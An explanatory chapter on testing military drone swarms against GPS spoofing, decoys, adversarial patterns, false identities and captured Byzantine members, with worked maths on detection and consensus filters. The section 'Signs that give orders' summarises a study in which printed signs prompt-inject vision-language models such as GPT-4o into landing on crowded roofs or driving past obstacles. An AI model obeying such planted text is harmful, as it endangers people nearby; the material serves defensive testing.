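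*Drone Hack*, by Shepard, Bhatti and Humphreys, describes a spoofing demonstration in June 2012 by the University of Texas, using a drone that the university owned. A false signal sent from half a mile away made the drone's receiver report that it was rising straight up, and the autopilot descended to correct for this. Nothing on board had malfunctioned, and the autopilot responded correctly to the false altitude.

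Some months before the Texas test, Iran claimed without proof to have captured an American drone by spoofing. The University of Texas at Austin's *Todd Humphreys' Research Team Demonstrates First Successful GPS Spoofing of UAV* calls the Texas test the first known unequivocal demonstration. According to Unmanned Systems Technology's *Adaptive Flight And University Of Texas Carry Out GPS Spoofing Tests* (2012), the drone had no protection and the conditions were ideal. The test showed that spoofing could capture a drone, but not how often it would work against one with defences.

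The receiver in Texas accepted signals in the right format as coming from satellites. Cryptographic authentication can test whether they do, but *A Survey of Security Challenges and Solutions for UAS Traffic Management* (2026) finds that it remains largely limited to military systems. Even with encryption, an opponent may be able to rebroadcast genuine signals with a delay, so a military drone still needs another way to check its position.

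### Checking a position against motion and sight

An inertial unit measures a drone's acceleration and rotation. The navigation software adds up these measurements from a known starting position and speed to estimate where the drone has gone. The unit uses no radio signal, so jamming and spoofing do not affect its measurements. The software can compare the inertial estimate with the satellite position and raise an alarm when the gap exceeds a limit.

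The difficulty is drift. A constant error b in the measured acceleration produces a position error that grows with the square of the time t:

position error = ½ b t²

An acceleration error of 0.01 metres per second squared puts an inertial position estimate 18 metres out after one minute and 1,800 metres out after ten. Navigation software therefore keeps correcting the inertial estimate with satellite positions. This works well in peacetime, but the inertial estimate is then no longer independent of the satellite one. If a false satellite position moves away from the true one slowly enough, the software treats the gap as inertial drift and corrects the inertial estimate towards the false position.

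Zeng and colleagues describe several attacks of this kind. In one experiment, researchers covertly introduced a 157-metre error into a road vehicle's calculated position within 100 seconds. Better sensor integration can greatly reduce such errors. One method in the survey used inertial data to help the receiver keep tracking the genuine signals, and cut the largest position error from 600 metres to 12 on a standard set of recorded attacks.

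A camera offers a different check. Software can estimate the drone's movement by adding up how ground features shift between frames, although the errors accumulate too. It can also match the view against a stored map, which gives an absolute position without drift but needs ground that the software can recognise. Zeng and colleagues note that visual checks depend on adequate light and on the drone's altitude. Visual checks are also likely to work poorly over open sea or fresh snow.

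Three position estimates are much more useful than two. Suppose the satellite receiver puts a drone 60 metres east of its planned track, while the inertial estimate puts it 10 metres east, give or take 15, and a map match puts it 2 metres east, give or take 5. The satellite position is clearly the outlier. With only the satellite and inertial estimates, the software could detect a disagreement but could not tell which was wrong.

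To test a drone against false navigation signals, engineers need to measure its true position with an instrument the signals cannot affect, such as a tracking laser on the range. If they rely on the drone's own log, a successful deception will look like a perfect flight. They should also record how long the alarm took and how far the drone had strayed by then, because a result of "detected" doesn't distinguish an alarm after two seconds from one after five minutes.

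False alarms need the same care. Zeng and colleagues report one detector with an accuracy above 99% and a false-alarm rate of 1%. If 20 drones each ran it once a second, they would raise about 720 false alarms an hour, and an operator would very likely switch it off. The survey also warns that the recorded attacks behind such figures have notable gaps in their coverage of newer and more complex interference, so a detector's score may be a poor guide to how it would perform against an opponent using newer methods.

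### When the whole swarm shifts together

A swarm can check for satellite spoofing in a way that a single drone cannot, by measuring the distances between its members by radio and comparing these with the distances implied by their satellite positions. If a single transmitter spoofs them all, every receiver computes nearly the same position, even when the drones are spread over a field, so the software can easily detect the mismatch.

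But suppose an attacker manages to shift every reported position by the same amount c. If z₁ and z₂ are the positions that two drones would otherwise report, the difference between them becomes

(z₁ + c) − (z₂ + c) = z₁ − z₂

which is what it was before. Checks between drones cannot detect the shift, however many drones there are. Park and Yoo (2026), in *Rigid-Covert GNSS Spoofing of UAV Swarms*, reproduced a published detector that works by such comparisons and simulated a slow common shift. It flagged the attack in 1.7% of cases, although it was set to tolerate false alarms at a rate of 5%. In other words, it was useless against this attack.

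Park and Yoo also analysed the gap between each drone's own satellite and inertial position estimates over the course of a flight. This caught all 20 simulated attacks at every speed they tried, with one false alarm in ten runs without an attack, while the autopilot's built-in check raised no alarm. Detecting an attack does not give the swarm its true position, so some of the drones also need an independent reference, such as a camera that recognises landmarks or a radio link to fixed beacons. With such references, the simulated swarm recovered the positions of the other drones to a median error of 0.39 metres while the satellite positions were off by about 10 metres.

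The references have weaknesses of their own. If a reference can itself drift at g centimetres per second, the slowest false shift that Park and Yoo's detector could catch in their simulations was approximately

2.66 g + 1.3 centimetres per second

For a reference that drifts at 2 centimetres per second, this comes to 6.6 centimetres per second, which would add up to about 40 metres in ten minutes. An assurance case that relies on a visual reference should therefore state how fast that reference drifts. It should also state what its references have in common, because detection fell from 100% to 17% when their errors were partly shared (10% "co-failure", in the paper's terms). Several cameras that use the same outdated map might fail in this way.

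A perfectly uniform shift is an idealisation, because it would need transmitters as far away as the satellites. In a second paper, Park and Yoo (2026), in *Detecting Formation-Preserving GNSS Spoofing of UAV Swarms through Transmitter Parallax*, look for the trace that a closer transmitter leaves. A signal from a satellite arrives as an almost flat wave, while one from nearby is noticeably curved. A drone at distance q from the centre of the swarm, across the line to a transmitter at distance d, receives the signal late by the equivalent of

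q² / (2d) = 45² / (2 × 5,000) ≈ 0.2 metres

for a drone 45 metres from the centre and a transmitter five kilometres away. One receiver on its own could not make use of so small a difference, but 16 drones that pool their measurements can.

In simulation, the pooled test caught the attack in 13–60% of ten-second windows in straight flight. It caught the attack in every window while the formation turned, provided that the receivers measured signal frequency precisely. An earlier countermeasure caught it in at most 5% of windows. At the 13% rate, the chance of missing the attack for five minutes would be 1.5% if the windows were independent, but they probably are not, because the geometry barely changes in that time. False alarms also accumulate over the 30 windows. Still, a swarm whose position is in doubt could turn to check it, and testers could measure how much time and battery the turn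 uses.

Both papers use only simulation. *A Survey on GNSS Spoofing Attacks on UAV Swarms* (2026) finds a gap in the available defences and calls for a theoretical framework for assessing them, so testers have no settled standard to follow. They should at least not choose the spoofed drones at random, because Zeng and colleagues cite work in which spoofing a few key members changed the heading of a whole swarm.

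### What the training left out

Detection software usually learns from examples and works best when objects look as they did in training, so an opponent has a strong reason to look different.

In *Four Battlegrounds*, the former Pentagon policy analyst Paul Scharre describes a test of a robotic system that DARPA, the US defence research agency, had developed under its Squad X programme to detect people. According to Business Insider, a team of Marines spent six days helping to train it. Eight Marines then put the robot in the middle of a traffic circle and tried to touch it without being noticed. They got past it easily. Two somersaulted for 300 metres, two crept up under a cardboard box, giggling the whole way, and another walked behind branches from a fir tree.

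HotHardware's *Marines Fooled A DARPA Robot With A Hilarious Metal Gear Solid Trick* reports that the developers had trained the algorithm to detect humans walking. The training therefore left out people who rolled, hid under things or dressed up as trees. The Marines cooperated for six days by walking in front of the robot, and then they tried to deceive it. A seventh day of walking would have added data and perhaps raised the system's score, but it would not have prepared the robot to detect someone hiding under a box.

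The story comes from one source, whom Scharre calls Phil, and gives no detection rates or ranges. It shows that cheap disguises can work, but not how often. Retraining the software on boxes and fir trees would counter those two disguises, but the Marines could find others. A sturdier defence is to add a check that does not depend on recognising people, such as flagging a cardboard box that crosses a traffic circle by itself, even if the software detects no person inside.

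Such a test should record the disguise, the closest distance reached and the software's output throughout each attempted approach. A count of detections and misses alone would not distinguish between two kinds of failure. If the software reported a box but ignored it, engineers may only need to change the rule for what counts as suspicious. If it reported nothing, they have a sensing problem.

### Decoys and adversarial patterns

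A decoy is an object built to resemble a target, such as a dummy lorry with the right outline and perhaps a heater to imitate a warm engine. A good one deceives people as well as software. An adversarial pattern is a set of markings computed to cause errors in a recognition model. A person may still easily recognise a lorry painted with one. A human observer can therefore judge how good a decoy is, but cannot tell by looking whether a pattern will work.

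Such patterns are possible because a recognition model turns many pixel values into a few scores. Suppose an image has 10,000 pixels, and a slight change to any one of them can move the score for "lorry" up or down by 0.001. Random changes of that size mostly cancel out, and move the score by about 0.001 × √10,000 = 0.1. If every change pushes the score the same way, it moves by 0.001 × 10,000 = 10, a hundred times as much. A model can therefore cope well with noise and still fail against a pattern, which is the same difference between average and maximum as before, but within a single image.

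Researchers often test patterns digitally by inserting them into image files. This is cheap and allows thousands of trials, but the model receives each pattern exactly as designed. In a physical test, researchers print the pattern and place it outdoors, where a moving camera may photograph it through dust or from an awkward angle. Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues (2025) note in *CHAI* that attacks based on small changes to an image often fail under real-world noise. Larger patches face limits on size and perspective. A digital test can therefore exaggerate the danger.

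A per-frame success rate can understate the threat from a deceptive pattern, because a drone takes many pictures as it approaches. If a pattern works in only 10% of frames, and the frames are independent, the chance that it works at least once in ten frames is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%. One bad frame matters more to a tracker that locks on to the first match than to one that waits for five matches in a row. Testers should therefore report results per encounter as well as per frame.

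It makes sense to search for weaknesses digitally and then build physical versions of the most promising attacks. The physical trial needs a plain lorry and a lorry with random paint for comparison, since any unusual marking might confuse the model a little. The record should include distance, angle, light, the raw images and the model's internal scores. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) lists "cognitive instrumentation" among its methods, which here would mean logging how close the model came to the wrong answer even when it gave the right one.

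Adding a second type of sensor is a common defence, because a pattern calculated to deceive a colour camera may not affect a thermal one. But every sensor relies on its own assumption. Lidar measures distance with laser pulses, on the assumption that a returning pulse has reflected off a surface. Burbano and colleagues cite research in which attackers injected false points into lidar data. A second sensor helps most when the opponent needs a separate method to deceive it.

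### Friend or foe

Recognition software may identify a lorry without establishing whose it is. In military identification systems, one vehicle therefore transmits a coded challenge, and a friendly transponder sends back the correct coded reply. Civil aircraft broadcast their identity and position without waiting for a challenge, and receivers largely accept these broadcasts without verifying them. *Electronic Warfare Cyberattacks, Countermeasures and Modern Defensive Strategies of UAV Avionics* (2025) covers attacks on transponders and these civil broadcasts.

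A correct coded reply is good evidence of a friend, unless the opponent has captured a working transponder with current keys. Silence is much weaker evidence of an enemy, because transponders break and jammers block replies. Armed forces publish few error rates for these identification systems.

Suppose an area contains 20 friendly vehicles and 5 enemy ones, and a friendly transponder fails to answer 5% of the time. On average, six vehicles will be silent, one of them friendly, so a rule that treats silent vehicles as hostile will be wrong about one in six of them. If the opponent raises the failure rate to 50% by jamming, without forging any messages, an average of 15 vehicles will be silent, ten of them friendly, and the rule will be wrong about two in three.

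The safest defence is to treat a silent vehicle as unknown and require other evidence before the swarm acts against it. Tests should count friendly vehicles from which the swarm receives no reply separately from enemies it accepts as friendly, at several levels of jamming, because a combined accuracy figure does not show which mistake the system makes. They should also record what the swarm did about each silent vehicle.

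### Signs that give orders

Some newer robots use a vision-language model, which takes in pictures and text and answers in text. An operator can ask for "a safe roof to land on", and other software turns the answer into movement. The model can also read writing in the scene and may treat it as an instruction, even though the designer assumed that instructions would come only from the operator.

Burbano and colleagues tested what happens when somebody puts up a sign. Their attacker cannot touch the vehicle or its software, but can query the same model beforehand and knows the standing instructions the designers gave it. They used two models from 2024, GPT-4o and the smaller InternVL2.5 8B, on three tasks. In the first, a drone had to choose between an empty roof and a crowded one. In the second, a drone had to find a particular police car, and the attacker labelled a different car to match.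 In the third, a car had to wait for pedestrians. The researchers used software to develop signs on one set of images and then tried them on images they had held back:

| Task | GPT-4o, no sign | GPT-4o, sign | InternVL, no sign | InternVL, sign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing a roof | 0% | 71% | 22% | 52% |
| Finding a police car | 0% | 91% | 15% | 67% |
| Waiting for pedestrians | 2% | 82% | 33% | 51% |

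The figures give the share of cases in which the model gave the answer the attacker wanted. InternVL often gave that answer even without a sign, so adding signs raised its rate in the driving task by only 18 percentage points, to 51%. Quoting only the columns with signs would overstate the effect. GPT-4o made almost no mistakes without signs, but signs redirected it much more easily than InternVL. Burbano and colleagues attribute this susceptibility to GPT-4o's better reading ability. If they are right, a more capable model could be more vulnerable to this trick unless its developers have trained it to resist. Models have changed greatly since 2024, so these percentages are no guide to any current model.

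Burbano and colleagues also ran the landing task as a continuous simulated flight. The drone always chose the safe roof without the sign, but the sign diverted it in 92% of runs. They did not fly a real drone, but they printed signs and placed them in front of a small ground robot that should have stopped for an obstacle. With GPT-4o, the rate of wrong "proceed" decisions rose from 4% to 88% with the sign on the obstacle and to 93% with the sign beside it. With InternVL, it rose from 17% to 54% and 42%, respectively. In one case, GPT-4o's written explanation mentioned the risk of collision, then cited the sign as a reason to proceed.

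For the comparison without an attack, the objects that had carried the signs were removed. Blank signs would have been a better control, because they would separate the effect of the words from the effect of a new object. Other results suggest the words matter. With poorly chosen wording, the signs worked on GPT-4o in only 6% of the landing images and none of the police-car images.

Because an attack's success depends on the sign's wording, tests that use weak signs can make a drone look safer than it is. An older method of producing signs succeeded in 6% of the landing images, while the new one succeeded in 73% of the same set. A test team that tried only the older method could have reported in good faith that the drone was nearly immune. The success rate of any attack in a test is a lower limit on what an opponent might achieve, so the report should state how hard the testers searched for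 stronger attacks.

Burbano and colleagues propose defences but do not test them. One is to filter out text in images. A filter for English would not be enough, because attacks using Chinese and Spanish signs also worked, and any text filter would also remove legitimate signs. Another defence is to authenticate instructions. They consider this impractical on public streets, where a robot may need to obey a stranger directing traffic, but a military swarm has a known chain of command and could accept orders only over a protected link. The same rule should cover spoken orders, because otherwise anyone nearby with a loudspeaker could give them.

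Authentication would not solve the whole problem, because some deceptive signs make false claims instead of giving orders. The sign on the dangerous roof read that it was safe to land there, and the police label on the civilian car was a case of tagging. A drone has to weigh such claims against other evidence, for example by checking with a rangefinder that the roof is clear. Tests therefore need signs that make false claims as well as signs that give commands. Testers should record the image, the full instructions, the exact version of the model, its answer and the action that followed, because the supplier may update the model without anyone touching the drone.

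### Three drones and one decoy

A swarm can look at the same object from several sides. A dummy lorry that fools a drone to the south may look like a painted sheet to a drone to the east. Burbano and colleagues have some indirect evidence for the value of extra views. Signs they designed for one particular picture worked 84% of the time on that picture and 48% on new ones, while signs they designed for many pictures at once worked 73% of the time on those and 71% on new ones. Extra views probably help against a careless opponent, but rather less against one who expected them.

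Suppose three drones vote on whether an object is an enemy vehicle, and two votes decide. Each drone correctly votes yes for 90% of enemy vehicles, and wrongly votes yes for 10% of harmless objects. If their errors are independent, the chance that the swarm misjudges a harmless object is

3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³ = 0.028

or 2.8%, which is a good deal better than one drone's 10%. Now the opponent sets out a decoy that fools the recognition model all three drones share. For that object the chance of error is 100%. The vote is also unanimous, so it looks like the strongest evidence the swarm can produce.

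How far should a commander trust a unanimous vote? Suppose that 10% of the objects in an area are enemy vehicles, 10% are such decoys and the rest are harmless clutter:

| Object | Number per 1,000 | Chance of three yes votes | Unanimous votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enemy vehicle | 100 | 0.9³ = 72.9% | 72.9 |
| Decoy | 100 | 100% | 100 |
| Clutter | 800 | 0.1³ = 0.1% | 0.8 |

Only 42% of the unanimous votes (72.9 of 173.7) are for real vehicles. If the decoys had been ordinary clutter, the figure would have been 98.8%. The drones' performance on vehicles and clutter is the same in both cases.

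Giving the third drone a thermal camera helps if the voting rule makes use of it. Suppose this camera is as accurate as the others on vehicles and clutter, but the decoy fools it only 20% of the time. Under the two-vote rule, the two ordinary cameras outvote it and every decoy still gets through. Requiring all three votes cuts the number of decoys that pass from 100 to 20, and 78% of unanimous votes are for real vehicles. However, the swarm then recognises 73% of enemy vehicles, compared with 97% under the two-vote rule. It also becomes easier to hide from, because an opponent can protect a real lorry by deceiving only one of the three drones. The best rule therefore depends on whether the opponent is trying to make the swarm accept decoys or miss real vehicles.

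Testers can measure how much the drones' errors overlap by saving each drone's vote and picture before the drones exchange results, assuming that every drone reports its actual vote. The clutter row in the table assumes one triple error per 1,000 objects. If the trials produce 40 per 1,000, the assurance case must use that rate. The trials should count decoys separately because an opponent will decide how many the swarm meets.

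## Testing coordination when a swarm member may be false or captured

The three drones that voted on a decoy could all be wrong, but each reported its own vote accurately. An opponent who controls one of the drones can make it send any message, including different false messages to different neighbours. Engineers call such a drone a Byzantine member. Tests of coordination therefore need to include deliberately false messages as well as late, missing or mistaken ones.

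### How a member becomes hostile

An opponent can capture a downed drone, change its software and send it back. It can also compromise a drone without touching it, for example through a software flaw or a corrupted update. It can impersonate a member of the swarm using only its own transmitter. It can also use one transmitter to impersonate many members at once, which computer scientists call a Sybil attack.

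Authentication defends well against impersonation. Each drone signs its messages with a secret key, and its neighbours reject any message without a valid signature. But a signature only proves that the sender had the key. A captured drone still has its key, so its false reports carry valid signatures. So do the mistaken reports of an uncaptured drone whose sensors someone has deceived. Hallyburton and Pajic (2025), in *Trust-Based Assured Sensor Fusion in Distributed Aerial Autonomy*, point out that a compromised drone is a network insider and bypasses cryptographic protection, so they look for evidence in the content of its reports instead.

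The number of false members an opponent gains by capturing a drone also depends on how the operators issue keys. Capturing one of 20 drones gives the opponent one false member if each drone has its own key, but may let the opponent invent 30 more if all 20 share a group key. An assurance case based on the assumption that "at most a fifth of the members are false" should therefore include the number of identities the opponent gains with each captured drone.

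### Agreement by averaging

The members of a swarm often have to agree on a number, such as a common speed or the position of a vehicle. In one simple method, each drone repeatedly sends its value to its neighbours and replaces it with the average of its own value and theirs.

Suppose three drones in a line each estimate a lorry's distance along a road. Their estimates are 0, 600 and 1,200 metres, and only the middle drone can communicate with both others. After one round of averaging, the estimates are 300, 600 and 900 metres. After two rounds they are 450, 600 and 750, and they continue to converge on 600.

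Now suppose the third drone is false and always reports 1,200 metres. The other two have 300 and 600 metres after one round, 450 and 700 after two, and about 575 and 783 after three. They eventually settle on 1,200. The false drone only needs to ignore the others, and it can do so without sending anything implausible or knowing what they are doing. *Resilient Asymptotic Consensus in Robust Networks* (LeBlanc, Zhang and colleagues, 2013) cites earlier proofs that a single member can lead a whole group to any value in this way.

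### Discarding the extremes

LeBlanc and colleagues analyse a filtering rule called W-MSR, short for Weighted-Mean-Subsequence-Reduced. The designer chooses a number F, the most false neighbours that any loyal drone is assumed to have. In each round, a drone does the following:

1. It sorts the values it has received.
2. It discards the F largest of the values above its own, or all of them if there are fewer than F.
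3. It discards the F smallest of the values below its own, or all of them if there are fewer than F.
4. It averages what is left, including its own value.

Suppose a drone is flying at 10 metres per second and its neighbours report speeds of 9, 10, 11 and 50. Plain averaging gives

(10 + 9 + 10 + 11 + 50) / 5 = 18

With F = 1, the drone discards the 50 and the 9, which leaves

(10 + 10 + 11) / 3 ≈ 10.3

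If a second false neighbour replaces the 11 with another 50, the drone still discards only one of them:

(10 + 10 + 50) / 3 ≈ 23.3

Plain averaging would have given 25.8, so the filter has become nearly useless. It is guaranteed to work only when at most F members are sending false values, and the drone cannot detect that there are more.

As long as each loyal drone has at most F false neighbours, its new value stays within the range of the loyal drones' current values. If a loyal drone kept a value higher than every loyal drone's value, that value would have to be false. The drone would also have discarded F values at least as high, which would have to be false too. It would then have at least F + 1 false neighbours, which contradicts the assumption. The same reasoning works for low values.

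A larger F protects against more false members but discards more good information. With F = 2 and the original speeds, the drone would discard 9, 11 and 50, and stay at 10. If its neighbours had a good reason to speed up, it would be slow to respond.

LeBlanc and colleagues simulated a network of 14 members and made the best-connected one false. Under plain averaging, it pulled the others' values outside their original range and prevented them from agreeing. Under W-MSR it could do neither, but it could still pull the agreed value to any point inside the range by starting at that point and never changing its value.

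The damage a lying drone can do depends on what the swarm is deciding. If the loyal drones' estimates of a lorry's position span 60 metres, a lying drone that reports a position within that range can cause an error of at most 60 metres. But if half of the loyal drones initially favour heading due north and half due east, a lying drone can choose any heading in between. Because the spread of loyal values limits the damage, testers should measure how wide it is in practice.

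The filter can also block legitimate orders. If a commander tells one drone to double the swarm's speed, its neighbours may discard the new value as extreme. *Resilient Leader-Follower Consensus to Arbitrary Reference Values* (2018) sets out network conditions under which members using W-MSR can still follow a value set by leaders. A test should include an unusual but genuine order to check that the swarm can follow its commander while rejecting false values.

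### What the network has to look like

Drones can all stay within a safe range without reaching agreement, because a drone that discards every value from outside its own group may never change its own value.

Zhang, Fata and Sundaram (2012), in *Robustness of Complex Networks with Implications for Consensus and Contagion*, give an example that scales to any even number of members. With 20 drones, the swarm has two groups of ten, and every drone can communicate with everyone in its own group and exactly one drone in the other. There are 100 links, and an opponent would have to remove at least ten drones to split the network, so by the usual standards it is very well connected. If one group starts at 10 metres per second and the other at 20, with F = 1, every drone receives one value from the other group and discards it as extreme. The speeds therefore never change, even though none of the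 drones is false.

A network property called robustness prevents this. In an r-robust network, for any two groups of drones that do not overlap, at least one group contains a drone with r or more neighbours outside its own group. A single drone must have all r outside neighbours, because ten drones with one outside neighbour each would all ignore what they hear.

LeBlanc and colleagues proved that 2F + 1 is enough when each loyal drone has at most F false neighbours that tell everyone the same thing. In outline, if a drone has 2F + 1 outside neighbours, up to F may be false and the filter may discard F more, which still leaves at least one honest value.

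If the whole swarm has at most F false members, and each still tells everyone the same thing, a different condition is necessary and sufficient for agreement. For any two non-overlapping groups of drones, either every drone in one group must have at least F + 1 neighbours outside that group, or at least F + 1 drones across the two groups must have that many neighbours outside their own group. The opponent then can't block agreement by capturing the few drones that hear enough from outside their group.

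A false member that sends different false values to different neighbours is harder to withstand. The network of links among the loyal drones alone must then be at least (F + 1)-robust. For a swarm of 20 in which every drone can communicate with every other, these conditions allow up to nine false members if each broadcasts a single value to all, but only six if they can send different values to different drones.

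Robustness needs links. If the false members broadcast, every drone needs at least 2F neighbours, though that may not be enough. LeBlanc and colleagues also give a way to build a network that is certain to work. Start with a small, fully linked group and connect each new drone to at least 2F + 1 existing ones. For 20 drones, this gives the following numbers of links:

| False members to withstand | Minimum from the neighbour rule | Using the construction |
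|---|---|---|
| 0 | 19 | 19 |
| 1 | 20 | 54 |
| 2 | 40 | 85 |
| 3 | 60 | 112 |
| 4 | 80 | 135 |

A full network has 190 links. The 54-link network copes with one lying drone, while the 100-link network of two groups can fail to reach agreement even when no drone is lying, so specifying only the number of links is inadequate. *A Survey of Graph-Theoretic Approaches for Analyzing the Resilience of Networked Control* (2022) describes the stronger network condition as a trade-off for a computationally tractable rule. W-MSR needs very little computing power, and no drone has to know the layout of the whole network.

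Someone still has to check that the layout is robust. Zhang and colleagues proved that this problem is coNP-complete, so no known method is fast for every network. Trying every pair of groups means checking about 1.7 billion pairs for 20 drones, which a computer can do, but about 3.6 × 10²³ for 50. *Determining r- and (r,s)-Robustness of Digraphs Using Mixed Integer Linear Programming* (2019) treats the check as an optimisation problem. A designer can also avoid the check by using a layout already proven robust, such as the construction above.

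The network also changes as the drones move. LeBlanc and colleagues showed that W-MSR does not need its layout condition to hold in every round, as long as it holds repeatedly and the gaps between occasions are limited. When they randomly removed about half of the one-way links in nine rounds out of ten, the 14 members still agreed, but more slowly. An opponent may not jam links at random, so testers should cut the links between groups first. If jamming removes up to k incoming links from every drone, robustness falls by at most k. A swarm that needs to be 3-robust after losing two incoming links per drone should therefore start 5-robust.

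Real drones also have momentum and receive messages late. *Resilient Consensus of Second-Order Agent Networks* (2017) extends this kind of filtering to such vehicles, even when they update at different times, as long as delays stay below a known limit. The assurance case should state that limit, because an opponent may be able to cause longer delays.

### Estimating trust

W-MSR does not try to identify false members, so it treats a drone that has sent absurd values for an hour the same as one that has been right all along. The alternative is to detect and isolate false members. *Resilient Average Consensus* (2022) uses this distinction to divide earlier research into two main categories.

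Detecting a false or captured drone is difficult partly because honest drones also make mistakes, such as missing vehicles behind trees or reporting vehicles that are not there. Hallyburton and Pajic argue that classical methods, which exclude a member for deviating from consensus, suit computers better than drones with cameras. They propose estimating trust gradually with a hidden Markov model, which treats trust as something that can't be observed directly and updates an estimate of it from indirect evidence.

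Each drone keeps its own estimate of how far it can trust each neighbour and each reported object. It uses a neighbour's position and camera to predict which objects the neighbour should have seen, and compares this prediction with the neighbour's report. Agreement counts in the neighbour's favour and disagreement against it. If α is the accumulated evidence in favour and β the evidence against, then

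average trust = α / (α + β)

Suppose trust is the agreement count divided by the sum of the agreement and disagreement counts. If both counts start at 1, trust starts at 1/2, and eight confident agreements raise it to 9/10. Hallyburton and Pajic also let disagreements count for more than agreements. If one disagreement then counts as ten, trust falls to 9/20.

The drone then gives trusted neighbours more weight when it combines reports. Suppose two neighbours with trust of 0.9 report a lorry 100 metres along a road, and a third with trust of 0.1 reports it at 110 metres. The plain average is 103.3 metres, and the trust-weighted average is 100.5 metres.

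That calculation assumes all three report the same uncertainty. Hallyburton and Pajic's formula also gives more weight to reports with a smaller stated error, as most methods of combining sensors do. If the distrusted neighbour reports an error one-tenth the size of the others', its weight rises a hundredfold and the answer becomes 108.5 metres. Designers who use such a formula should therefore limit how small an error a member can report, and testers should check that the limit works.

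To test the method, Hallyburton and Pajic built a dataset in CARLA, a driving simulator, with 50 drones whose downward-facing cameras recorded ten frames a second over a town. The drones shared lists of objects rather than images. The researchers estimate that this needs about 35 kilobits a second, compared with nearly 500 megabits for uncompressed high-definition video. However, without the images, drones can't visually check a suspicious report from a neighbour.

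One case study used 25 of the drones, some of which were made to report nonexistent objects after 1.5 seconds. Precision, the share of reported objects that were real, fell quickly. It stayed low without trust estimation but recovered to near its earlier level with it. The trust estimates were about 80% accurate, on a scale where 100% means complete trust in everything true and none in anything false.

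They also varied the number of drones from 10 to 50 and attacked up to half of them, both adding invented objects and removing real ones. Trust estimates improved as the swarm became denser, because more drones could see the same ground. In a separate test with invented objects, performance declined as the share of attacked drones rose, but trust estimation consistently helped.

This method cannot detect a false object reported where only one drone can see, because no other drone has a view to compare. An opponent could choose such places deliberately, but the simulated attackers injected errors at random across their fields of view. The simulation also ignored delays and lost messages. A good starting estimate of trust allows a few reliable drones to outweigh many doubtful ones, but Hallyburton and Pajic warn that a wrong estimate can seriously weaken detection. Captured drones make this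 harder because the swarm has good reason to trust them at first.

W-MSR and trust estimation therefore provide different evidence for an assurance case. W-MSR has a proof that holds for any lie, as long as F and the network conditions are right. Trust estimation has no such proof, but it can identify a liar and may cope with more of them. A swarm could use trust estimates to decide which members to keep and W-MSR to limit the influence of those that remain.

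### Checking identities and keeping records

Physical checks can help expose false identities. The swarm can time radio signals to measure the distances between its members, as it does to check for satellite spoofing, and compare the results with the positions they report. If a member reports a position 900 metres away but the measured distance is 400 metres, something is wrong. A transmitter can appear further away by delaying its reply, but the delay adds the same distance for every receiver, so several receivers in different places can usually detect it if most of them are honest. Five supposed drones whose signals all come from the same spot are also suspicious.

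Checking that each drone's signal comes from a different place makes it more expensive for an opponent to imitate many drones, because the opponent needs a transmitter in each place. The check does not detect a captured drone that reports its true position but sends false sensor data. Testers should count how many false identities pass the check, and how many genuine drones fail it when they fly close together or when buildings reflect their signals.

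With a shared ledger, every member keeps an identical copy of a record of messages. A blockchain is one way to build such a ledger. *Counter Autonomy Defense for Aerial Autonomous Systems*, Duntz's master's thesis at Purdue University, explores a blockchain-based method for networks with Byzantine members. The main benefit is that a member can no longer tell one neighbour "north" and another "south" without leaving evidence. If each false member had to tell everyone the same thing, W-MSR could withstand nine false members instead of six in the fully linked swarm of 20.

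But a ledger can also store false information. The drones must agree on what goes into it, which uses bandwidth and works only if the number of false members stays below a limit. If jamming splits the swarm, the two halves may end up with different records. Comparing signed messages with a few neighbours might provide much of the same benefit with fewer resources.

*A Zero-Trust Approach to Autonomic Swarm Security, Resilience, and Safety*, from the Abu Dhabi research institute TII, combines several of these ideas. Zero trust means assuming there are threats inside the swarm and authenticating every contact, however familiar the sender. When one drone reports something odd, others check it, and the swarm discounts the report if they disagree. The principle is sensible, but the paper proposes it without testing how well it works. The paper also suggests that a few powerful "mother" drones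 could direct many cheap ones. An opponent would gain much more from capturing a mother than a cheap drone, so testers should not treat all members as equally dangerous if captured.

### Messages that only software understands

Developers can also use machine learning to train drones to create their own messages. Each message may be a list of numbers that helps the group perform well in training but has no agreed meaning. This learned communication can be efficient, but developers usually train the drones on the assumption that every sender has learned the same code and is working toward the same goal.

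If one drone reports a lorry at a particular place, another can check by looking, but it can't check a message such as "0.31, −1.2, 0.07" in the same way. Small changes to the numbers may also have a large effect on the receiver, as with adversarial patterns in images.

Filtering each number in a message separately can produce a nonsensical message, even if each number is safe on its own. Suppose three loyal drones vote on where to send the swarm's only relay and write their choices as (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1). The middle value in each position is 0, so the filtered message is (0, 0, 0) and the relay goes nowhere, which none of the drones proposed.

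Developers can train the swarm with hostile messages. Duntz proposes using reinforcement learning, which improves behaviour by trial and reward, to reduce the effect of adversarial inputs on drones flying in formation. This may help against similar attacks, but an opponent can train a new adversarial policy against the finished swarm. Testers should also train such a policy and repeat the test whenever developers retrain the swarm. For important decisions, it is safer to require a plain message that other members can check.

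### Earning trust before lying

An opponent can have a captured drone behave perfectly until a false report would do the most harm. The attack in Hallyburton and Pajic's case study began after 1.5 seconds, or about 15 camera frames, so the study provides little evidence about a drone that starts sending false reports after an hour of accurate ones.

The update rule determines how much this patience is worth. Take a simplified trust score based on the formula above, with ten fully confident reports a second. In the "fading" versions below, each new report reduces the weight of all older ones by 1%. The table shows how long trust takes to cross 50%:

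| Rule | Losing trust after 10 honest minutes | Regaining trust after 10 minutes of lies |
|---|---|---|
| Lies count once, no fading | 10 minutes | 10 minutes |
| Lies count ten times, no fading | 1 minute | 100 minutes |
| Lies count once, fading | 7 seconds | 7 seconds |
| Lies count ten times, fading | 1 second | 24 seconds |

If old reports fade, a member that behaves well for an hour can get away with hardly any more lying than one that behaves well for ten minutes, rather than six times as much. But the opponent can then alternate between short lies and short periods of honesty. A designer could respond by making good reports fade faster than bad ones.

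No rule can detect a false message before a drone sends it, and one such message may be enough to misdirect the swarm. Even a fully trusted member should therefore have limited influence, and serious or irreversible decisions should require independent confirmation.

### Getting loyal members expelled

The last rule in the table also penalizes an honest drone that points its sensors at the sun for a second. An opponent can exploit this to make an honest drone look dishonest, either by deceiving its sensors or by having several false members contradict its reports. Both methods rely on the swarm treating disagreement as evidence of dishonesty.

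False accusations add up even without an opponent. Suppose a detector checks each drone once a minute and wrongly accuses a loyal one 0.1% of the time. Over an hour, the chance of accusing a particular loyal drone is

1 − 0.999⁶⁰ ≈ 5.8%

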